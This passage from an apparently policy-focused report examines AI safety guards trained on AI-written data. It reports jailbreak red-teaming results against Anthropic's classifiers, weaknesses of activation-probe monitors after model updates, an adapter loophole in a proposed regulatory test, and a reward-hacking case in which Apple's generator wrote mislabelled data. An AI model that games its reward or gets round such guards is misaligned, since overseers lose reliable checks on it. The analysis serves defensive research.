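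Roblox Guard's training set has 384,233 examples, of which 173,831 come from this process. The other 210,402 come from three public datasets with their own labels, but DeepSeek-R1 also wrote explanations of why the messages in many of these examples did or didn't break the rules. With those explanations included, about 84 per cent of the training examples contain text that a model wrote for this project. A developer could accurately describe the dataset as either 45 or 84 per cent synthetic, so a law limiting the synthetic share would need to define what counts as synthetic.

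An alternative is to require several judges to agree. Choi and colleagues asked three models from different companies to place each example in one of thirteen categories of harm or mark it as unharmful. They kept an example only if at least two models chose the same category, so they discarded any that all three models considered harmful but put in different categories. This removed 4.8 per cent of the examples on medicine, finance and law. The full training set, which also included general material from other sources, had 56,653 examples.

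The vote probably improves the labels, but it handles hard cases in the opposite way from ShieldGemma. It removes examples the models disagree on, while ShieldGemma's selection method sends examples a model is uncertain about to a person. If the three judges split over the question about the missed tablet, it would be dropped from the training data, and the guard would not have been trained on it when a real user asked it. If two of them agreed, their answer would decide how the policy applies, without the knowledge of the staff who wrote it.

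The constitutional method goes further in one respect, because the category in the constitution supplies the label before any example exists. Sharma and colleagues compare training sets of different relative sizes without giving the number of examples, and say they withhold some details for security. They report that when a trained guard refused too many harmless questions on a subject, the developers added that subject to the permitted list, generated new data and retrained. This preliminary experiment suggests a different kind of human control, in which staff correct the rules instead of the labels.

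HaloGuard applies the method on a larger scale. Its 1,259,451 records consist of 440,545 harmful messages, 602,769 harmless ones close to a policy boundary, and the 216,137 in the general pool. It was trained on 1,227,290 of them, more than a hundred times as many as Llama Guard was trained on.

| Guard | Training examples | Who or what wrote the text | Who or what set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
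| Llama Guard (2023) | About 10,500 | People wrote the messages; a model wrote the answers | People |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | 10,500, plus altered copies | Mostly models | People, by majority vote |
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Relative sizes only | Mostly models, with a harmless pool from contractors | Mostly the category in the constitution |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 (2025) | 384,233 | Models for 173,831; public datasets for the rest | AI judges for the synthetic part; the original labels for the rest |
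| ExpGuard (2026) | 56,653 | Models, chatbot users and authors of older datasets | Three models, by agreement on the category |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (2026) | 1,227,290 | Mostly models, imitating real messages | The category in the constitution, with automated checks |

In the newer projects, human judgement has moved to writing the policy and checking the finished guard, and models do most of the work in between. At Roblox, three policy experts labelled each of the 2,872 examples in the evaluation set, and at least two had to agree on a label. Domain experts annotated ExpGuard's 2,275 test examples. This division of work might satisfy a requirement for human approval of the guard, but it would be harder to argue that it satisfied one for human approval of the training data.

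### When the guard's mistakes train the generator

None of these pipelines changes the generator's weights. Even in the automated red teaming that Sharma and colleagues describe, the model invents new jailbreaks from descriptions of known attacks in its prompt, and it is no more capable afterward. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a pipeline that does train the generator, using the guard's mistakes.

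They wanted a guard with only 300 million weights, which is small enough to run quickly and cheaply. Much of the preparation is familiar. People wrote seed examples, models expanded these and public data into a million messages, and AI judges voted on whether the labels were right. The loop comes afterwards:

1. The developers train the guard on a mixture of existing datasets.
2. They measure how badly it does on each training example, and discard the worst 20 per cent as probable errors.
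3. From the remainder, they keep the examples that are harder than average.
4. They fine-tune the generator, a seven-billion-weight model without the usual refusals, on these hard examples.
5. The generator writes 10,000 new examples, and the guard trains on them.

In a second version, reinforcement learning replaces the fine-tuning in the fourth step. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards. Here the reward is the guard's loss, a standard measure of error. If the guard gives probability *p* to the label attached to an example, the loss is:

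loss = −ln(*p*)

Suppose the generator writes four questions meant to be forbidden under the health rule. The guard gives the first two a 90 per cent chance of being forbidden, the third 50 per cent and the fourth 10 per cent. The guard's losses are about 0.11, 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. The method subtracts the batch's average loss from each and divides by the standard deviation to get rewards of −0.77, −0.77, −0.12 and 1.67. Training pushes the generator towards questions like the fourth, which the guard wrongly judged to be permitted. A separate penalty discourages the generator from changing too much at once.

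The reward is seriously flawed because the loss is also high when the guard is right and the label is wrong. A generator asked for a forbidden question could write "what time does the pharmacy close". A good guard might give this a 1 per cent chance of being forbidden, for a loss of 4.6, twice that of the best genuine attack in the batch. Ilin and colleagues found that their generator earned high rewards for mislabelled data by producing unsafe text when asked for safe text, and the reverse. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its reward without doing what its developers wanted.

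The results on ToxicChat, a public set of real messages to chatbots, were mixed. F1 combines the share of harmful messages a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, at one threshold. AUPR summarises the trade-off between the two across all thresholds. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Guard | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| After one round with a fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
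| After adding reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator improved one measure and worsened the other, though both improved or held steady on three other test sets. Reinforcement learning didn't help, and a second round made the guard clearly worse. With less constrained reinforcement-learning methods, the generator soon broke down and wrote strings of repeated words and symbols. This small experiment used a badly designed reward, so it doesn't show that such loops must fail, but it also showed nothing close to runaway improvement.

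The structure of Apple's loop is still closer to what the proposed bans target than a single pass, in which a fixed generator writes data for a guard, only the guard improves, and the process ends. In the loop, each model's output changes the other's weights, and a better guard gives the generator a harder opponent in the next round. The earlier argument for exempting guards relied partly on the idea that a program that only returns verdicts cannot contribute to the next round of AI development. Apple's guard does contribute, because its verdicts are the training signal for a seven-billion-weight language model.

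Under *A Narrow Path*, both models would be found systems, and the guard's role in training the generator would be about as large as possible, since it supplies the entire reward. The phrase "recursively self-improve" in Khanna's bill also fits better than before, although a court would have to treat the two models as one system. A limit on computing would have little effect. Even if an inspector added all the rounds together, a generator trained on a million tokens per round would need about 240,000 rounds to reach the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval.

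Read literally, the separation test does not exempt this loop. Its first condition is that the data train only a separate guard, but here the generated examples and their rewards also train the generator. The loop meets the second condition because it leaves the guarded chatbot's weights unchanged, though it would fail that condition too if the generator were the chatbot itself. A drafter could extend the exemption to any generator that a company uses only for making guard data. That would let the company use AI to make a general language model better at writing attacks, and somebody would have to make sure the company never used that model for anything else.

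Repetition alone is a poor reason to treat a project as recursive. ShieldGemma's developers say they can repeat their selection and labelling to improve the guard, but people label the new examples each time and the generator doesn't change. HaloGuard's developers describe continuous red teaming that supplies new attacks for the guard to learn from. That is closer to Apple's loop, particularly if nobody reviews the attacks before training, but the model that writes the attacks need not be retrained.

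Apple's researchers were surprised that the extra training had brought no stronger gains, so they read some of the data and discovered the mislabelling. A company that ran the rounds automatically and checked only whether the generator's rewards were rising would have seen what looked like steady progress.

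## What a guard does at run time and how well it works

An exemption for AI-written safety data is worth having only if the guards trained on it block harmful answers without blocking too many harmless ones. Most published figures come from companies testing their own guards, and the results depend heavily on the threshold, the subject and the language.

### From a score to a block

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, describe the usual design. The guard reads the conversation and predicts one word, either "safe" or "unsafe". It gives each word a raw score, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability that the text breaks the policy:

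P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s* − *u*))

Here *u* and *s* are the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe". Suppose the health guard from the previous section reads the message about doubling blood pressure tablets and gives a *u* of 2.0 and an *s* of 0.5. The probability is then about 82 per cent. For the harmless question about why doctors double the dose, *u* might be 2.0 lower than *s*, which gives about 12 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent blocks only the first message, and a threshold of 90 per cent lets both through.

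A guard's confidence can differ from its accuracy, so a score of 82 per cent doesn't mean it is right 82 per cent of the time. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the two for six general chat models used as moderators and four dedicated guards. The average gap was 20.5 percentage points for the chat models and about 13 for the guards, leaving out test sets that overlapped with a guard's training data. Hu reduced the chat models' overconfidence by dividing the difference between the raw scores for the two verdicts by a constant, from 2.7 to 9.0 depending on the model. A constant of 3 turns 82 per cent into 62 per cent. The verdict at a 50 per cent threshold stays the same, because dividing doesn't change which raw score is higher. Since confidence can differ this much from accuracy, an operator has to choose a threshold by testing it on messages whose correct labels are known.

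An output guard has to decide whether to stop an answer before the answer is finished. Sharma and colleagues give every token of a training answer the label of the whole answer, so the guard learns to estimate from the first tokens whether the full answer will be harmful. Training starts by counting each token's score separately and gradually shifts to counting the highest score so far. This matches how the guard runs in use, where a decision to stop can't be undone.

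An output guard that scores every token has 500 chances to raise a false alarm in a 500-token answer, so a developer may want it to ignore brief spikes in the score. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on an open output guard, describes a base version that stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.91 or three in a row score at least 0.86. The answer would continue after scores of 0.87, 0.88 and 0.60, but a third score of 0.86 would stop it. The user would already have seen the text before the third token.

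The software around the guard also has to work. During Sharma and colleagues' tests, a bug sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the output guard had flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have beaten the guards completely until the researchers traced the result to this bug.

### What Anthropic's 2025 tests found

Anthropic published results for a prototype, an updated version and a public demonstration. The best figures don't all come from the same system.

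The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. The central estimate, based partly on participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours. None of their 113 submissions got all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Individual questions were less well protected, and more than 30 submissions got a substantial answer to the easiest one.

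The researchers also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. With only Claude's own safety training, about 14 per cent succeeded. Adding the input guard reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding the output guard as well reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai. A guard that blocks nearly half of all traffic will block a lot of attacks, so the 3,000 hours are weak evidence about any guard a company could use in practice.

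The updated version covered only chemical weapons. Its developers fine-tuned a smaller model, greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. They tested it with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts instead of human attackers. Sharma and colleagues report that 86 per cent of these succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4 per cent against the guarded version. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The guards added 23.7 per cent to computing costs.

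The rise in refusals was small partly because the policy covered a narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false-alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74 per cent, more than four times the rate under the narrow policy. Even under the narrow policy, the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so people with legitimate reasons to ask about the subject are the most likely to be refused.

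In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

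The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, although an operator could retrain them after spotting a successful attack. Still, the demonstration is probably better evidence than the 4.4 per cent figure of how the guards perform against determined attackers, because participants could adapt to the guards in a way the 10,000 synthetic prompts could not.

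### The 2026 successor

The 2025 design used one guard to read the question and another to read the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes a replacement guard that reads the answer together with the question. An answer that looks innocent by itself may be plainly harmful when read with the question that prompted it. This change roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it required 50% more computation.

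The final system reduces the cost by checking most traffic very cheaply. An activation probe, which reads the chatbot's internal signals, scores every exchange. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

If the probe gives a suspicious exchange a raw score of 1.0 and the larger guard gives it −3.0, the final score is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 31 per cent. The larger guard can therefore correct the probe's false alarms before they affect a user, so the probe can be oversensitive.

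Cunningham and colleagues counted a weakness as serious if one attack got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the target questions. They compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, tested again | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
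| Small guard first, larger guard if needed | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger guard if needed | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This rate of serious weaknesses is the lowest in the table, but it rests on a single event. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance alone. The improvement over the system with two guards and no probe could easily be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for that two-guard system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

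The evidence on extra computing and refusals is much stronger. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the guard adds about 1 per cent to computing, down from 23.7 per cent. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, an 87 per cent drop from the first generation if measured against the 0.38 points from the 2025 study. In the direct comparison above, the older design refused 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the final system's reduction was closer to a third. The two-guard system without a probe refused fewer chats than the final one.

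The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. It counts all the chats the system flagged, including any harmful ones, so the share of traffic that was harmless but refused can be no higher.

### Why most alarms can be false

A guard can catch nearly all harmful chats and still flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 chats, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its guard flags 95 per cent of the harmful chats and 0.38 per cent of the harmless ones, roughly the rates the updated 2025 guards achieved, it flags 950 harmful chats and about 3,800 harmless ones.

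| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chats | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless chats | About 3,800 | About 995,200 | 999,000 |

The guard flags about 4,750 chats and is right about 950 of them, or one in five. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are 999 harmless chats for every harmful one. In general, if *h* is the share of chats that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

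share of flags that are right = *hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Catching every harmful chat would raise the share of correct flags only from 20 to 21 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would raise it to about 66 per cent. If only 100 of the million chats were harmful, about one in 41 of the original guard's flags would be correct.

The successor's results suggest that harmful chats on its subject are rarer than in this example. It flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic, or 500 chats in a million. If 1,000 in a million had been harmful and the system had caught 95 per cent of them, it would have flagged at least 950. So either there were fewer than about 530 harmful chats per million, or the system missed a lot of them.

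The same problem affects other kinds of detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a detector that prevents 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of genuine interactions. When attacks fall from one in 100 interactions to one in 1,000, the share of its interventions that are correct falls from 47.6 to 8.3 per cent. One remedy is to run the check mainly where attacks are more common. Anthropic's probe has a similar effect. If it sent 55,000 of a million chats to the larger guard, including all 1,000 harmful ones, one in 55 of the chats that guard checked would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000.

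Whether one correct flag in five is good enough depends on what the operator does with a flag. Refusing 3,800 harmless questions in a million seems worth it to stop 950 requests for help with chemical weapons. Closing the accounts of 3,800 people or reporting them to the police would be much harder to defend.

### How open guards compare

Outside researchers can test guards with publicly downloadable weights, and the results are considerably worse. Hu ran Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Aegis on about 1,200 English examples, roughly half of them harmful, from six public test sets. All four had lower average false-alarm rates than the general chat models, which averaged 32.9 per cent. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful examples, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent.

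ShieldGemma did badly on these tests partly because its policy differs from theirs. Its developers trained it on only four types of harm, so it passes other material that the test sets label harmful. Anthropic's guard against chemical weapons would also do badly, since its constitution treats counterfeiting and hacking as permitted.

Hu's method for choosing a moderator weighs false alarms against misses:

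cost = (1 − *h*) × *f* + *h* × *k* × *m*

Here *m* is the share of harmful content that the model misses, and *k* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among the chat models in the same study, OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8 per cent of harmless content and missed 54.1 per cent of harmful content, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6 per cent and missed 8.7 per cent. If 5 per cent of messages are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the weighted error per message is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen, so OLMo is the better choice even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen, so Qwen is better. For a weapons guard, *k* should probably be far higher than ten, and a lawmaker comparing guards would need to know the value each developer assumed.

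Newer guards aren't better on every test. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports miss rates for the first three versions of Llama Guard. On harmful prompts from WildGuardTest, a public test set, the miss rate fell with each version, from 60.9 to 43.6 to 34.9 per cent, while false alarms rose from 2.4 to 4.4 per cent. On the real messages in ToxicChat, the first version missed 53 per cent and the third missed 50 per cent.

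More recent figures come mainly from papers that present rival guards. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guards on answers from five test sets, using F1, which combines catching harm with avoiding false alarms. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama Guard 4 scores 64.4, slightly below the 65.1 of its smaller predecessor, and the largest Qwen3Guard model scores 81.3. In *Exstill* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 17.8 to 29.2 per cent for two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It seems to raise fewer false alarms largely by letting more harm through, which helps to explain why it scores below Qwen3Guard on F1.

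*HaloGuard 1.0* claims a better balance for its smaller version, with 4.3 per cent false alarms and 9.5 per cent misses across seven test sets. These are its developers' own figures. The false-alarm rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, because the test sets include harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, and most real traffic doesn't resemble harmful prompts.

A guard's score on a public test set can also be too high if its training data included the same or similar examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guards from seven organisations and reports a 57.2 per cent drop in performance on new prompts. The paper suggests overlap with the training data as a possible cause. A regulator who relied on published scores could easily approve a guard that scored well mostly because it had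 been trained on similar examples.

### Specialised subjects and other languages

General-purpose guards can miss harm that depends on technical knowledge. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset because of its risk. A guard that doesn't detect this meaning may not flag a request for help hiding one. Choi and colleagues report that ExpGuard beats WildGuard by up to 8.9 per cent on questions and 15.3 per cent on answers in their test of finance, medicine and law. ExpGuard's training data came from the same project as the test, which probably gave it an advantage.

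The losses in other languages can be much larger. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards in ten African languages. The researchers started with questions from a project involving 155 experts, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 wrote a set of rules for each question, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke those rules. The researchers then machine-translated the rules and conversations. The table gives F1 scores and sizes, in billions of weights, for six of the guards.

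| Guard | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Llama Guard 3 works from a fixed policy, so its low English score partly reflects rules it never learned. gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't have this limitation because it takes its rules from the operator at run time, but its smaller version still lost 19 points on the translated examples, and the larger one lost 43. Some of the loss may come from the translations, since native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages, and the rest were filtered by a quality cut-off set after those checks.

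Chatbots have improved faster than guards in less widely used languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test on 13 recent models and found that the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe answers about as often in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in widely used languages, with gaps of no more than 1 per cent. An open guard might therefore be weaker in Swahili than the chatbot it protects.

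### What AI-written data adds

A limited search found no study that trained the same guard once on human-written examples and once on synthetic ones and compared the results. Comparing existing guards doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data, because they differ in other ways too. Roblox Guard 1.0, which was trained partly on AI judges' labels, scores 81.4 in *RealGuard*, well above Llama Guard 3, but the two have different base models, policies and amounts of training data. ShieldGemma's labels came from people, and its high miss rate in Hu's tests has more to do with its narrow policy than with who labelled the examples.

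There is better evidence that synthetic data is more useful than no training data. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained guards with a larger Claude model that they had only prompted, with instructions and sometimes 32 examples. The trained guards stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and used less computing power. They also improved with more training data and more ways of rewriting it.

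*BARRED* (2026) tries to do without human-written training data by having AI models generate it from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples. The paper reports that the resulting small guards are more accurate than both specialised guards and much larger general models. If outsiders confirmed this result, it would strongly support synthetic data, but it still wouldn't show how the same guards would have performed if trained on human-written examples.

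More synthetic data doesn't always help. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe gained nothing from using more than about a quarter of the available examples, and Apple's guard got worse on one measure after training on its generator's output. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that generated messages can also inflate a guard's test scores because they are tidy. That concern applies to Anthropic's 10,000 synthetic attacks and is one reason the human tests matter.

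AI-written messages can also be harder for a guard to classify than human-written ones, if designed to be. *NodeSyn* (2026) tested guards on questions about self-harm. One guard classified 13.69 per cent of the human-written questions as safe, and 56.35 per cent of the questions that the paper's method generated. The generated questions exposed failures that the human-written set mostly missed, but this result doesn't show that training on them would improve a guard.

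A fair experiment would have to hold either the number of examples or the budget equal. Human-written data might well work better if the number were equal, because real messages are more varied and an expert can judge a borderline case. Holding the budget equal is closer to the choice developers face, and a developer could then afford far more synthetic examples. Sometimes developers have to use synthetic data. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) points out that it is often impossible to collect real messages before a product launches, and that nobody can list every unsafe prompt by hand. Ilin and colleagues add that generated messages can help protect privacy by reducing the need to use real people's conversations.

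The case for permitting AI-written guard data therefore rests on speed, coverage and cost, and much less on evidence that the examples are better. A ban that allowed guards but required people to write all their training data might not make the guards less accurate for a given number of examples. It would probably make the datasets smaller and the updates slower. Slower updates could matter, because the first participants in Anthropic's demonstration got through all eight questions on the sixth day.

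## What the guard and the guarded model have in common

Many guards began as copies of a chat model, and some can't run without the chatbot they check. A guard trained on a chatbot's writing may also pick up some of the chatbot's mistakes. These links are a problem for the separation test, which is based on the assumption that a guard and its chatbot are separate, so a developer can improve one without changing the other.

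### Guards that began as chatbots

Meta built Llama Guard from a Llama model, and Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma. Lek and colleagues made their guard, LLaDA-Guard, by fine-tuning the general model LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 40,000 labelled examples. In each case the developer trained a copy, so the original model didn't change.

Whether this counts as "improving an AI" depends on what happens to the copy. OpenAI has published figures that help test the claim that fine-tuning makes a guard worse at everything except returning verdicts. It made its gpt-oss-safeguard guards by fine-tuning two general models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) compares each guard with the model it was made from. All scores below are percentages.

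| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Guard made from it | gpt-oss-20b | Guard made from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling content correctly under several policies at once | 32.5 | 46.3 | 32.1 | 43.6 |
| General knowledge in 14 languages, low reasoning effort | 74.1 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| The same test, high reasoning effort | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 76.8 |
| Short factual questions | 16.8 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
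| Obeying a developer's ban on a phrase when a user tries to extract it | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |

The guards are much better than their parent models at labelling and much worse at resisting tricks. Their general knowledge is about the same at high effort and four or five points better at low effort, though OpenAI doesn't explain the gain. They are still general models, so if an AI had written their training data, it would be hard to argue that a rule against any AI improving another didn't apply. LLaDA-Guard also kept some of its parent model's ability to write. Lek and colleagues used it to rewrite unsafe prompts without training it further, and about 61 per cent of the rewritten prompts were safe.

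OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but it tested the guards' behaviour in chat because anyone can download them and ignore the advice. This is a problem for the separation test, because a company could train a guard on AI-written data and then use it to replace its old chatbot. The company would have used AI-written data to build its next chatbot without ever changing the guarded model's weights. Most guards are much smaller than the chatbots they protect, so they would usually make poor replacements. The swap is more plausible when the two models are the same size, as they would be if gpt-oss-safeguard-120b were guarding gpt-oss-120b.

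### Guards that read the chatbot's internal signals

An activation probe has its own weights, but it relies on the chatbot for almost everything else. As a language model processes a message, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. A simple probe takes one such list and calculates:

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the chatbot's list of numbers, *w* is the probe's list of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The expression *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in *w* by the matching number in *h* and adding up the results. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the total into a probability.

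Real lists usually contain thousands of numbers, but suppose *h* is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), *w* is (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and *b* is −0.5. The multiplication gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and adding *b* gives 0.6. The probe converts this to a probability of about 65 per cent that the message is harmful.

To train a probe, developers run labelled messages through the chatbot, record *h* for each one and adjust only *w* and *b*. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training simple and more elaborate probes this way, using a layer from the middle of the model. Google has since added probes to Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The labelled messages can be synthetic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on generated conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could seriously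 harm the user, then tested them on real conversations. Given one high-stakes example and one ordinary one, the probes scored the high-stakes one higher more than 91 per cent of the time on average, about as well as medium-sized language models.

Training a probe doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it passes the separation test. But the probe relies on the chatbot's processing for the hardest step, interpreting the message, which is why it adds so little computation.

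It also means that changing the chatbot can break the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the old probes again. Updates that only stored the weights less precisely to save memory rarely did much damage. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54 per cent of the probes lost at least five percentage points on the measure used in the high-stakes study, and about 14 per cent became too inaccurate to use. Probes for private information had large drops most often, in 57 per cent of all their tests, compared with 8 per cent for probes meant to tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

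The damage was usually easy to repair. In a smaller set of tests, Duan fixed all 111 failing probes by realigning the updated model's signals, without any new labels. A company that fine-tunes its chatbot every month would still have to recheck its probes each time. An inspector can test a text guard on its own, but approval of a probe means little unless it specifies which version of the chatbot it covers.

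Google has also used AI to design probes. Kramár and colleagues gave an existing design to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly write and revise programs. AlphaEvolve produced a new design that beat the other probes they tested. The separation test covers only training data, so it doesn't settle whether a ban should allow AI-designed probes. The new design improves only the guard, but a company could use the same kind of search to look for better chatbots.

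### Small weights added to a frozen model

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while its original weights stay fixed. The usual type is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write as:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, two much thinner tables whose product has the same shape as *W*₀. The rank *r* sets how thin they are, and *α* scales the effect of their product. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 16 million weights, and an adapter of rank 8 adds 64,000 more, an increase of 0.4 per cent.

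LLaDA-Guard was trained as an adapter. An operator could therefore keep a single copy of LLaDA, switch the adapter on to check a message, and switch it off to write an answer. The guard and the chatbot would then share all of LLaDA's original weights, but the chatbot would write the same answers as it would without the guard.

A problem arises if the operator leaves an adapter on while the chatbot is answering. The file containing *W*₀ is unchanged, so the company could claim that it never altered the chatbot's weights, but the chatbot would behave as though it had. Duan compared adapters that ran alongside a model with the same adapters added permanently into its weights. The two setups differed on whether the probe had a large drop in only three of 720 matched pairs of tests. A literal reading of the separation test might therefore let a company train its chatbot on any AI-written safety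 data it liked, provided it put the results in an adapter. To prevent this, the test would have to count every trained weight that is active when the chatbot answers a user.

Other designs blur the line between the guard and the chatbot without training the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems might feed the guard's signals directly into sampling, the step at which the chatbot picks its next token. The guard would then influence what the chatbot writes as well as whether the user sees it.

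An operator could also ask the chatbot itself whether a message is harmful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found this method reasonable when computing is plentiful, although probes did substantially better with enough training data. Tillman and Mossing also tried describing the monitoring task to the model and then reading its signals with a probe. If the operator only asks the chatbot for a verdict, there is no separate guard and no guard training data, so the separation test does not apply.

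### Guards that follow any written policy

gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing about whether a message breaks its operator's policy, which doesn't have to be about safety. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to find fake reviews. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a set of policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for the same guard.

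This further weakens the argument that a guard is harmless because it only returns verdicts. A developer could write a policy that accepts only correct, clearly explained solutions to programming problems, then use the guard to grade possible training material for a chatbot. A probe for chemical weapons couldn't do this. OpenAI's published tests cover moderation, so they don't show how well the guard would grade solutions.

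This kind of guard also reduces the need for an exemption. If a new threat appears, the operator can edit the policy without generating data or training anything. OpenAI says it can update the policies for its internal version, Safety Reasoner, faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, so the approach doesn't depend on AI-written labels.

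OpenAI says that narrow classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering them for more complex risks. Reasoning about every message is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of OpenAI's total computing. The company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to Safety Reasoner. An exemption limited to narrow guards would still cover useful systems, but it would leave out one of the most flexible.

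### Traits that pass through unrelated data

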